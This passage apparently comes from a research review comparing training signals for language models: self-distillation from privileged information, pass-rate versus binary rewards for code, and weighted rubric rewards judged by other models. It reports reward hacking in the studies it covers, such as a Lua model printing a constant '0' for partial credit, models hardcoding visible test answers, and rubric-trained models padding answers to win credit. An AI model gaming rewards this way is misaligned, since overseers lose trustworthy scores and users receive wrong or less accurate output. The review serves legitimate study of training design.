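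One of the paper's examples shows how a reason can leak information too. The problem is to find how many solutions the equation 2x + 3y = 763 has. The student found that x = 380 − 3k and y = 2k + 1 for any integer k, and answered that there are infinitely many, which is right for integers. But the reference solution counts only the 127 non-negative solutions. The critic, which had read the reference solution, objected that the student "failed to consider non-negative constraints". The student could not have found this mistake by checking its work, because the constraint isn't in the problem.

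When an attempt ran out of space without reaching an answer, the critic wrote out the rest of the solution. The plotted example shows a hopeless attempt, and its training signal looked much like the signal from a reference solution. Kara and Ersoy kept such cases rare by choosing problems on which the model nearly always gave a properly formatted answer, so their result may not extend to attempts too confused to correct.

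The paper doesn't test a reason-only version, though one would be easy to make. The critic could copy the correct steps, name the error and stop. Copying would still protect the correct steps, but the student would have to work out the correction.

### Leakage

A model that learns from a better-informed copy of itself may start to act as if it had the same information. In *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a model was trained with a copy of itself that had read reference solutions. It then wrote that "the reference solution uses 9 values" while solving a statistics problem, although its prompt contained no reference solution. Such remarks became steadily more common over 100 training steps. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

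This is called leakage. The student is pushed towards choices that only someone who had seen the answer could make. Yang and colleagues trace it to the self-distillation loss, which they split into two parts:

L = L* + I(token; solution | task, earlier text)

L* measures how far the student's prediction is from the self-teacher's average prediction over all the solutions the self-teacher might have been shown. I is the mutual information, which measures how much the self-teacher's prediction depends on the particular solution. Training can reduce L* but not I, because the student never sees the solution.

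For example, suppose the Countdown solution is equally likely to appear as 5 × 8 + 2 or 2 + 8 × 5. The self-teacher gives "5" a probability of 0.9 as the first number after reading one version and 0.1 after reading the other. A student that hasn't read either can do no better than 0.5, which leaves a loss of

0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

however long it trains. Each training example still pushes the student towards the version that the self-teacher happened to read. On average, the pushes cancel. Yang and colleagues argue that they don't cancel in practice, because each update changes the weights that the next one starts from. The student can also lower its loss by learning to guess the solution's particular choices from the problem. This is easiest when the data set has only one solution per problem, so the pushes for that problem always go the same way.

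Early in training, the useful part of the signal is large and the student improves. As the student approaches the self-teacher's average, that part shrinks but the pushes towards particular solutions remain, which would explain why accuracy rises and then falls. The researchers also tried passing on less of the self-teacher's prediction. Leakage increased during training in every version, and it was worst when they passed on only the most probable token.

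The mathematics applies to anything that changes the self-teacher's predictions, including an error message. The practical risk is probably smaller with a message about a division by zero, because the student could learn to notice that error in its own program, whereas it can't learn to tell which nine values an unseen solution used. The leakage experiments used worked solutions, so they don't measure this difference.

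### Letting the verifier set the direction

The remedy in *Self-Distilled RLVR* is to stop the student imitating the self-teacher. The verifier, which checks the final answer, decides whether an attempt's tokens become more or less probable. The self-teacher only decides by how much. The method, RLSD, starts from GRPO's advantage A and gives each token

Aₜ = A · [(1 − λ) + λ · clip(wₜ, 0.8, 1.2)]

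For a successful attempt, wₜ is the self-teacher's probability for the token divided by the student's, and for a failed attempt it is the inverse. "Clip" moves values outside the range to its nearest end. λ starts at 0.5 and falls to zero over the first 50 steps, after which the method is ordinary GRPO.

The failed attempt 5 × (8 − 2) has a GRPO advantage of −0.58. Based on the critique column of the earlier table, w for the bracket is 0.50/0.02, or 25, which is clipped to 1.2. For the "5", w is 0.30/0.90, or about 0.33, which is raised to 0.8. With λ at 0.5, the advantage becomes −0.64 for the bracket and −0.52 for the "5". The mistake is penalized more, but the good start still becomes less probable because every token in a failed attempt gets a negative advantage.

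Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. Across five visual reasoning benchmarks, RLSD averaged 56.18 per cent, compared with 53.86 for GRPO, 52.49 for self-distillation from worked solutions and 51.49 for the untrained model. RLSD's self-teacher was given only the final answer, so the model learned more from less information when the verifier controlled the direction of its updates.

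Like GRPO, RLSD provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. This is a serious limitation for feedback that gives only the reason for failure, because stated reasons should help most in those groups.

### Falling below the untrained model

Heakl, Shaker and colleagues (2026) report worse results for plain self-distillation in *CEPO*. They trained two models for 50 steps on 3,000 geometry problems and tested them on five visual mathematics benchmarks. They write that self-distillation scored below the untrained model on four of the five, but their full results vary by model. Both versions they tried, OPSD and SDPO, lowered the 2-billion-weight model's scores on all five benchmarks. SDPO also lowered the 4-billion-weight model's scores on all five, while OPSD lowered them on three.

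| Training | 2 billion weights, average (%) | 4 billion weights, average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.73 | 58.36 |
| GRPO | 41.17 | 57.43 |
| OPSD | 34.96 | 56.23 |
| SDPO | 35.70 | 55.75 |
| CEPO | 43.43 | 60.56 |

The self-teachers in both versions read only the correct final answer, and even SDPO received no error messages. The drop is therefore evidence against training a model to imitate a copy of itself that knows the answer, but it doesn't show whether giving reasons for failure helps. GRPO also lowered the larger model's average, so leakage isn't the only possible explanation for a drop at that size.

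CEPO keeps RLSD's rule that the verifier sets the direction, but uses a wrong answer to change the weights. It compares the predictions of two self-teachers, one that reads the correct answer and another that reads the final answer of a failed attempt. If both give the word "therefore" a probability of 0.4, the ratio is 1 and the word gets no extra credit. If they give the next step in the algebra 0.6 and 0.2, the ratio is 3 and the step gets more credit in a successful attempt. The wrong answer helps to find the tokens that matter, although nobody explains why it is wrong. Heakl and colleagues used a learning rate five times higher for CEPO than for the other methods, which may explain some of its lead.

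### Ranking answers, hints and reasons

In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of self-distillation for mathematics, Robert and Qader (2026) rank privileged information by how much of the solution it gives away. They consider the final answer riskiest, followed by the worked solution, the chain of reasoning, a plan, a rubric, and finally feedback on errors. Their test is whether the student could reconstruct the information once it is taken away.

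They also describe a way that showing answers can do harm, largely regardless of wording. A self-teacher given the answer has no need to hesitate, so it assigns low probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student then learns to skip the checking it needs when it doesn't have the answer. This matters most for thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Robert and Qader cite experiments by Kaur and colleagues in which privileged information cut such models' accuracy by up to 17 per cent of its original value but helped ordinary instruction-tuned models.

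The review presents its ranking as only partly supported, and one of its main pieces of evidence doesn't fit it well. It classes the critiques in Kara and Ersoy's experiment as information a student could reconstruct, but for wrong attempts those critiques contained the final answer and the rest of the solution. By the review's own test, they belong near the risky end of the ranking. Their success suggests that matching the text to the attempt can matter more than how much the text reveals.

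The largest comparison, *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Zou, Penaloza and colleagues, 2026), conflicts with the ranking more directly. It tested 16 kinds of privileged information on tasks that take many actions: household chores in a text game (ALFWorld), operating everyday apps (AppWorld) and customer service for a shop (τ²-retail). The table shows success rates for two 4-billion-weight models, one ordinary and one thinking, after training with text from the stronger of two generators. The full record contains a successful attempt's actions, their results and the reasoning behind them.

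| What the self-teacher read | Ordinary: ALFWorld | Ordinary: AppWorld | Ordinary: τ²-retail | Thinking: ALFWorld | Thinking: AppWorld | Thinking: τ²-retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.4 | 7.8 | 36.7 | 47.0 | 4.7 | 62.6 |
| Checklist | 52.3 | 12.4 | 43.6 | 81.1 | 5.5 | 65.3 |
| Summary | 68.2 | 14.9 | 44.0 | 80.1 | 5.9 | 62.4 |
| Strategy and likely mistakes | 70.4 | 15.6 | 44.2 | 87.8 | 6.8 | 66.1 |
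| Full record | 87.9 | 29.9 | 49.1 | 91.0 | 11.9 | 51.5 |

For the ordinary model, the full record beat every hint on every task, and a 30-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. The thinking model also gained most from the full record on two of the tasks. On customer service, where it already did well, the full record lowered its score by 11 points, while the strategy hint raised it by 3.5.

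A full record may help more here than in mathematics because it shows how the environment responds, which the student can use on other tasks. When Zou and colleagues gave the self-teacher the record of a different household task, the ordinary model scored 34.8 after training, compared with 87.9 when the record matched the task. This shows that most of the gain came from the record's content. The experiments with error messages lacked this shuffled control.

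An answer that doesn't show how it was reached can make the self-teacher almost perfect and still teach the student nothing. In a modified version of the household game, completing a task revealed a code, and success depended only on giving that code. With the code in its prompt, the untrained model succeeded 98.1 per cent of the time, but training with a self-teacher that had read only the code brought no improvement. This is an extreme case, because the code was arbitrary, unlike the answer to a mathematics problem.

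Zou and colleagues better predicted the score after training by measuring where the text changes the self-teacher's predictions. A judge marked the mistaken steps in failed attempts, and the researchers measured how much more the text lowered the probabilities of the student's tokens at those steps than at the same point in other attempts at the task. This measure correlated positively with the score after training for all nine combinations of model and task, though the correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.94. The result fits the explanation for the mathematics critiques, which also lowered token probabilities mostly at the error.

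Taken together, the results support a ranking that depends on the task and the model:

- As something to imitate, the final answer alone comes last. It is more useful under RLSD and CEPO, where the verifier decides the direction of each update.
- Worked solutions beat hints for ordinary models on long tasks in unfamiliar environments. Hints are safer for thinking models that already do the task well.
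- A critique that corrects the student's own attempt beats a worked solution in mathematics, on the evidence of one small experiment with a much larger critic.

These comparisons don't establish where a bare reason for failure would rank, because none of them includes one. The checklists came closest, since their author had read one of the student's failed attempts, but they listed what to do, not what had gone wrong. The nearest evidence is still SDPO's programming test, which favours using reasons alongside the model's own successes.

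## Does credit for passing some of the tests lead to correct programs?

Giving only the reason for failure also rules out partial credit. In programming, partial credit is easy to compute because graders usually run each program on dozens of test cases. A common form is the pass-rate reward, which gives k / K to a program that passes k of K tests. A binary reward gives nothing unless the program passes all K tests.

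The pass rate is attractive because it distinguishes between failed programs. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with GRPO and a binary reward. In about 60 to 70 per cent of groups, every attempt received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from those groups.

Suppose four attempts at a problem pass 90, 90, 50 and 10 per cent of the tests. With a binary reward, all four get zero and GRPO makes no update. With the pass rate as the reward, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the advantages are about 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51.

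This update helps if the first two programs are nearly right. But they might be shortcuts that work only on small inputs, while the last program uses the right method and has one mistake that makes most of its answers wrong. GRPO then reinforces the two shortcuts and most heavily penalizes the program that needs only one fix.

Rewarding the pass rate also affects the advantages in groups that contain a correct program. If the first attempt passed every test, the advantages would be 1.05, 0.77, −0.35 and −1.47. The remaining shortcut would still become more probable, with an advantage of 0.77, whereas under a binary reward its advantage would be −0.58.

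### The same training with two rewards

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* and kept everything else the same. They trained three models on 3,521 problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset, a collection of interview-style exercises. Each run lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem. They used GRPO for all three models and repeated the comparison on one of them with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows average results on 403 test problems. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test.

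| Model and algorithm | pass@1, binary (%) | pass@1, pass rate (%) | pass@16, binary (%) | pass@16, pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

In the first of these settings, the model learned faster at the start when the reward was the pass rate, but the run with the binary reward caught up. The early lead was smaller with RLOO, perhaps because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences between failed programs. By the end, pass@1 was about the same under both rewards in three of the four comparisons and 2.2 points lower with the pass rate in the fourth.

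Rewarding the pass rate lowered pass@16 in all four comparisons, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. Two points is about eight problems, and the researchers do not report how much results vary between runs, so any one of these differences could be chance. The drop in all four comparisons is more convincing, although they all use the same test problems. Yao's small Countdown experiment gave a similar result, with partial credit raising pass@1 but not pass@8. Rewarding partly correct programs may make a model settle on fewer approaches, but neither study tested this.

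The two rewards led models to solve nearly the same problems, which suggests that partial credit did little to help them learn problems that were otherwise too hard. In the first setting, the two versions agreed on 97 per cent of the training problems, with both solving 2,650 and both failing 774. Only the binary-reward version solved another 52, and only the pass-rate version solved another 45. The two versions agreed on 94 per cent of the test problems.

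### Where the extra signal points

The pass rate did give a richer signal. Among groups whose rewards were not all equal, 77.5 per cent contained at least three different values, and almost half of the attempts scored strictly between zero and one. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore examined whether the resulting updates moved the model towards correct programs.

They took an early checkpoint from a pass-rate run and found 392 problems on which all 16 attempts had failed but a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, could write a correct program. They made one small GRPO update from the failed attempts and measured

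Δ = log π_after(correct program | task) − log π_before(correct program | task)

A positive Δ means the update made the correct program more probable. Δ was close to zero for most problems, but it was clearly higher when the researchers added a rewritten version of the correct program to the group and gave it a reward of 1.

This second result is unsurprising, since the rewritten program resembled the one whose probability was measured. The test also considers only one correct program per problem, and an update might make a different one more probable. Updates from single attempts suggest a reason for the near-zero result. In many groups, some attempts made the correct program more probable and others made it less probable, so their effects largely cancelled out.

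In one of their examples, the task is to find, for each cell in a grid, the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12345. One attempt multiplied all the numbers together and divided by each in turn. It passed 84 per cent of the tests, then ran out of time when the numbers became too large. Another attempt was closer to the reference solution but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. Scoring by pass rate ranked the first attempt higher, although no small fix would make its method fast enough.

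To find out how common this was, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to compare each failed program with the correct one. It classed some as near misses that a small change could fix, and others as dead ends because they used the wrong algorithm, were too slow or were tailored to the tests. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both kinds. In 116 of those (36.5 per cent), the highest-scoring dead end passed more tests than the highest-scoring near miss. The best near miss did at least as well in the rest, so the pass rate is an informative but often wrong guide to which programs are close to correct.

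In 57 per cent of all 392 groups, at least one dead end had a positive advantage while a near miss had a negative one. This share depends heavily on the judge, and fell to between 21 and 27 per cent with GPT-5.4. The share of groups in which a dead end scored highest stayed between 29 and 37 per cent across every judge and prompt tested.

### Giving hard tests more weight

Giving more credit for harder tests did not help in an experiment by Li, Liu and colleagues. They based each test's weight on how often three models, one of them DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, passed it. Training that same model with GRPO and these weights gave a pass@1 of 40.4 per cent and a pass@16 of 55.3 per cent, both slightly lower than when the reward was the ordinary pass rate. They also trained with the pass rate for the first 256 steps and a binary reward for the rest. This gave 40.6 and 57.8 per cent, almost the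 same as using a binary reward throughout. Starting with partial credit seems to do little harm, but it brought no lasting benefit here.

Wang, Liu and colleagues got better results from a more elaborate correction. They argue that easy tests dominate the pass rate because there are so many of them. For 53 per cent of problems in the TACO collection, more than 90 per cent of the tests were easy enough that, before training, over 80 per cent of their model's attempts passed each one.

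Their example has 100 easy tests, which 95 per cent of attempts pass, and 10 hard ones, which 20 per cent pass. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, for a pass rate of 0.82. Program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones, for a pass rate of 0.50. Weighting each test by exp(−2ρ), where ρ is the share of attempts that pass it, makes a hard test worth about 4.5 times as much as an easy one. A still scores higher, 13.5 to 10.8, because there are so many easy tests.

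The researchers' method, VeRPO, also divides by N(ρ), a smoothed count of the tests with a similar pass rate:

weight = exp(−2ρ) / N(ρ)

The 100 easy tests together now count about as much as a single test, and so do the 10 hard ones. B scores 0.41 and A scores 0.13. VeRPO adds the advantage from this score to the advantage from an ordinary binary reward, so passing every test still gets extra credit.

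The table compares versions of the method on Qwen3-8B, which had up to four tries at each problem and received the test results after each one.

| Training reward | LiveCodeBench (%) | Codeforces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, standard GRPO | 30.50 | 31.61 |
| Binary, VeRPO without partial credit | 30.64 | 34.68 |
| Pass rate alone | 29.64 | 29.41 |
| Corrected partial credit alone | 31.14 | 37.62 |
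| Full VeRPO | 33.07 | 40.44 |

On Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems, VeRPO beat GRPO by 8.8 points. The second row shows that about 3 of those points came from other changes, including a bonus for solving a problem in fewer tries and leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Partial credit accounts for the other 5.8 points. On LiveCodeBench, nearly all of the 2.6-point gain came from partial credit.

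Li, Liu and colleagues' experiments don't contradict VeRPO's gains, because they included neither a correction for the number of tests nor a sum of partial credit and a binary reward. The two sets of results also partly agree, since the ordinary pass rate did worse than binary GRPO on three of five benchmarks in VeRPO's experiments too. So did difficulty weights without the correction, the version closest to the one that had already failed.

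VeRPO's average gain over GRPO was 1.3 points when the model had only one try at each problem in training and testing, compared with 3.1 points with four tries. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained an average of 3.5 points across four benchmarks. Wang, Liu and colleagues report pass@1 but not pass@k for larger k, so their results don't show whether VeRPO avoids the loss in pass@16 that came with the ordinary pass rate.

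### Paying for a program that runs

Some graders also give credit for getting a program to run at all. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) tried this while training Qwen3-4B to write Lua, a language with much less public code than Python. A program earned 1 for passing every test and 0.2 if it ran without an error but gave a wrong answer.

During training, partial credit rose faster than the credit for correct programs. The model often announced a "draft" answer and wrote a program that printed a fixed value, such as "0", regardless of the problem. The table shows two runs with partial credit and one with a binary reward, all scored on fully correct programs.

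| Reward | LiveCodeBench problems (%) | Codeforces problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 23.00 | 24.76 |
| With partial credit, first run | 18.57 | 13.33 |
| With partial credit, second run | 20.16 | 15.62 |

Two more binary runs with the same settings scored 19.87 and 21.58 per cent on LiveCodeBench, so the difference there may be due to chance. The gap on Codeforces is much larger (9 to 11 points), but that test has only 105 problems and the comparison uses only one binary run.

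Printing a constant can get a higher expected reward than trying to solve the problem. Suppose a serious attempt is correct 5 per cent of the time, runs but gives a wrong answer 50 per cent of the time, and crashes otherwise. Its expected reward is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. Printing "0" almost never crashes, so its expected reward is about 0.2. This advantage is greatest in an unfamiliar language, where serious attempts often crash. If they never crashed, they would always get at least 0.2, and trying to solve the problem would be the better strategy.

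Scoring a program by its pass rate gives no credit merely for running, but a program that always prints the same answer can still earn partial credit. One exercise that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues adapted asks whether a number is non-prime, and the tests shown are 2 (false) and 10 (true). A program that always prints "True" passes half of them. The researchers also tried basing the reward only on the tests visible in the prompt, and the model was very likely to write the expected answers directly into its code.

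Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, make the case for this kind of credit. In their benchmark of several models, about a quarter of failed programs printed nothing, often because the model had computed an answer and forgotten to print it. A binary reward treats this small mistake like complete nonsense. They designed a reward that rises in stages:

| What the program does | Reward |
|---|---|
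| Cannot be parsed as Python | 0 |
| Has valid syntax | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |

They combined this with a score for security, trained a model with 1.3 billion weights, and tested it on only 20 problems. After the most successful run, 60 per cent of the model's programs had valid syntax, up from 45 per cent, and one program (5 per cent) passed at least one test, up from none. Two other reinforcement learning runs lowered the share with valid syntax to 15 and 25 per cent.

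The reported average rewards also don't fit the formula. All the programs received full marks for security, which contributes 0.4 to the combined reward, and the staged score contributes up to 0.6. If 60 per cent of programs had valid syntax, the average should be at least 0.47, but Sijwali and Saha report 0.41. The evaluation may have used a different score from the one they describe.

The staged-reward paper did not compare its reward with a binary one, and lists that comparison as future work, so its experiment doesn't contradict the Lua result. The experiment shows that such a model can get better at early stages like syntax. But the reward also gives 0.6 to a program that prints "0", three times as much as the Lua model received.

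Luo, Tan and colleagues gave no partial credit when they trained DeepCoder, an open model released in 2025 with 14 billion weights, because partial rewards could lead to reward hacking, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B*. A program earned a reward of 1 for passing every sampled test and 0 otherwise. For problems with many tests, the grader used the 15 hardest, according to The Decoder's *DeepCoder 14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*. Training raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench from 53.0 to 60.6 per cent. This shows that a binary reward can work well at this scale, but not that partial credit would have done worse. The Lua experiment is better evidence that partial rewards can lead to reward hacking.

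A binary reward can work even when success is very rare. Before Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Fortran, it succeeded in only 158 of about 172,000 attempts at the training problems. The reward was zero for the first several steps, yet training raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench problems from about 0 to 15 per cent. The training prompt included general advice about Fortran, but the test prompt did not. The training set also ranged in difficulty, so the model could start with the few problems it sometimes solved, which would not have been possible with only hard problems.

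### When intermediate rewards are safe

Ng, Harada and Russell worked out in 1999 which intermediate rewards can never change the best policy, meaning the best rule for choosing actions. The trainer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays for the change in potential at each move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is 1 if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. This method is called potential-based shaping. Any other form of extra reward changes the best policy in at least some environments.

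Suppose a model writes three drafts of a program, which pass 50, 90 and 70 per cent of the tests. The potential is the latest draft's pass rate. With γ at 1 and a starting potential of zero, the trainer adds 0.5 to the reward for the first draft and 0.4 for the second, then subtracts 0.2 for the third. The potential must return to zero when the task ends, so the trainer also subtracts the remaining 0.7. The extra rewards add up to zero, as they would for any drafts. The model finds out sooner how it is progressing, but gains no extra reward overall from a program that passes only some tests.

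A pass-rate reward leaves out the last deduction, so the model keeps the 0.7, its final program's pass rate. The extra rewards therefore depend on what the model writes, and the guarantee no longer applies.

The ideal policy is the same whether the reward is binary or the pass rate, because a correct program earns the maximum of 1 under both. But the pass rate can reverse the ranking of policies that fall short of the ideal, and a model that cannot yet solve a problem reliably has to choose between such policies. Suppose one approach always passes 90 per cent of the tests. Another passes all the tests on 30 per cent of attempts and 20 per cent of them on the rest. Under the pass rate, the first earns 0.9 and the second averages 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. Under a binary reward, the first earns nothing and the second averages 0.3.

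Restoring the deduction would remove this problem, but also the benefit for GRPO as described here. GRPO gives each attempt one advantage based on its total reward, which would again equal the binary reward, so the four failed programs at the start would all have an advantage of zero. Potential-based shaping can help only if the training method gives credit to individual steps or drafts. VeRPO scores each draft separately, but it rewards the draft's quality rather than its improvement over the previous one, so the guarantee does not cover it either.

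## What does partial credit from a written rubric teach a model?

Developers can't use a test suite to decide whether medical advice is sound or an essay is well argued, as they can to score a program. They often write a rubric instead, which is a list of weighted criteria, and have a language model judge each criterion in turn. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, point out that people can read the criteria, see why an answer scored well, and change what training rewards. People can't do these things with a reward model that returns only one number.

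The usual reward, which Gunjal and colleagues used in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2026), is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge decides the answer meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. This is the pass-rate reward with criteria in place of tests.

Suppose a user says their father has chest pain and a numb left arm. The vital criterion, telling the user to call an ambulance, has a weight of 5. Five easy criteria have a weight of 1 each: naming possible causes, advising rest, asking about medication, listing risk factors and recommending a follow-up visit. An answer that meets all the easy criteria but never mentions an ambulance earns 5/10, or 0.5. An answer that says only "Call an ambulance now" also earns 0.5, so the trainer treats the two answers as equally good.

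GRPO can then train the model to add more easy material. If four attempts all leave out the ambulance and meet five, three, three and one of the easy criteria, their rewards are 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Their advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the answer with the most tips becomes more probable.

Rubric training does raise scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeats the weighted-sum method on Qwen3-4B, with a separate model for each subject. The average over seven benchmarks rose from 39.2 to 45.6. The writing score on WritingBench rose from 49.2 to 64.6, and the research score on ResearchQA rose from 51.8 to 62.9, but both of those benchmarks use rubrics. For two multiple-choice tests, which don't use rubrics, the score rose by 3.6 points on GPQA-Diamond and fell by 2.6 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

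### When the judge credits what is missing

A rising rubric score can mislead because the judge credits something that the answer doesn't contain, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

To measure the first problem, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models then regraded the answers with the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit but all three frontier models rejected.

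With the weak judge, the rejected share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. By the end, the model was mostly learning how to get credit it hadn't earned. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion, when they inferred a claim that wasn't in the answer, or when the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

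In an example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

They also tested how far credit depends on the required content, using 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training. GPT-5.5 removed everything that met the criterion from each answer but left the generic statements in. Both graders still credited most of the answers they had credited before the edit, GPT-4o-mini 82.0 per cent and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8 per cent. When the edit removed generic statements instead, they still credited 93.1 and 95.0 per cent.

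This problem can also occur without partial credit, since a careless judge could give full marks to a bad answer. But a rubric of 30 criteria gives the model 30 chances to find a grading mistake that raises its reward, and under a weighted sum each mistake adds to the reward separately.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

Better judges don't solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and had the three frontier models compare its answers with the untrained model's. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. They also rated the answers on a seven-point scale without the rubric:

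| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The drop in conciseness could be acceptable if the answers are fuller, but the drop in factual correctness is harder to justify. As training went on, answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

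The rubrics rewarded this, because about 90 per cent of their weight went to criteria that ask for something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Less than 9 per cent went to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. Training raised the share of presence criteria that the model met from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance is natural, because it is easy to list what a good answer should contain but much harder to list every way it could be misleading or bloated.

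The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, based on one training run per setting. It also doesn't show whether the problem comes from the criteria or from adding up their scores.

### The same criteria, combined differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the cleanest test of the second possibility, because it keeps the wording of the criteria fixed and changes only how the trainer combines them. It reports two measures. "Coverage" is the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, under question-specific criteria similar to those used in training. "Appropriateness" is the score under a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

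One alternative is to sort the criteria into two to five groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. For the chest-pain question, one group might contain the ambulance, the possible causes and the advice to rest, which have a total weight of 7, and the other might contain the remaining three criteria. An answer that fails only the ambulance criterion would then earn 0.3 instead of 0.5.

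Grouping also changes what is worth improving. Suppose the model mentions the ambulance 10 per cent of the time and each of the other two points in that group 90 per cent of the time, independently. For a small increase in the probability of meeting a criterion, the expected reward rises at these rates:

| Criterion | Weighted sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Calling an ambulance | 0.5 | 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.567 |
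| Naming possible causes | 0.1 | 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.063 |

An easy point is now worth little until the model can also make the vital one.

The researchers' own method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, which withholds the group's credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training runs.

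| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria worth three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
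| ProRubric with partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

The weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. A model trained this way answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria. Length alone doesn't explain the drop, because the version with half the length limit wrote 42 per cent less and did hardly any better.

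Giving more weight to critical criteria didn't help either, in a version that also removed the weight from duplicates and formatting and penalized needless tests. GRPO's formula may explain why. If the ambulance is worth 15 instead of 5, the four attempts that omit it earn 0.25, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.05, but GRPO divides by the spread, so their advantages are the same as before. A higher weight matters only when at least one attempt in the group meets the criterion.

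Putting the same criteria into all-or-nothing groups recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, so the way scores are added up causes a substantial part of the harm. But partial credit itself does not seem to be the cause. A single mark from 1 to 10 also gives partial credit, and it recovered slightly more. ProRubric did about as well when each group could earn partial marks. In all these versions the judge has to consider several criteria together, so the model can't earn points for each one separately. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore doesn't claim that all-or-nothing scoring is better.

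The results also don't count against a binary reward. ProRubric with a single group is close to one, since the judge gives one yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer. In about two-thirds of its groups of attempts, every attempt received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. It still beat the weighted sum on both measures, and its coverage was only 1.5 points lower than the full method's.

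Every trained version in the table still gave less appropriate answers than the untrained model. The groups' scores are still added together, so extra material can still raise the total. The rubric's omissions matter too, as Mahmoud and colleagues argued. When the researchers added one criterion to the weighted sum, requiring the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2. That gain was nearly as large as the one from grouping, although the new criterion largely overlaps with the physicians' criteria. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1.

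All these scores depend on one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It agreed with individual physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on HealthBench's measure). With a judge from the same family as the training judge, the drop under the weighted sum was 8.2 points instead of 28.1. Two judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers. Among the pairs where each had a clear preference, one chose the untrained model's answer about two-thirds of the time and the other nearly always.

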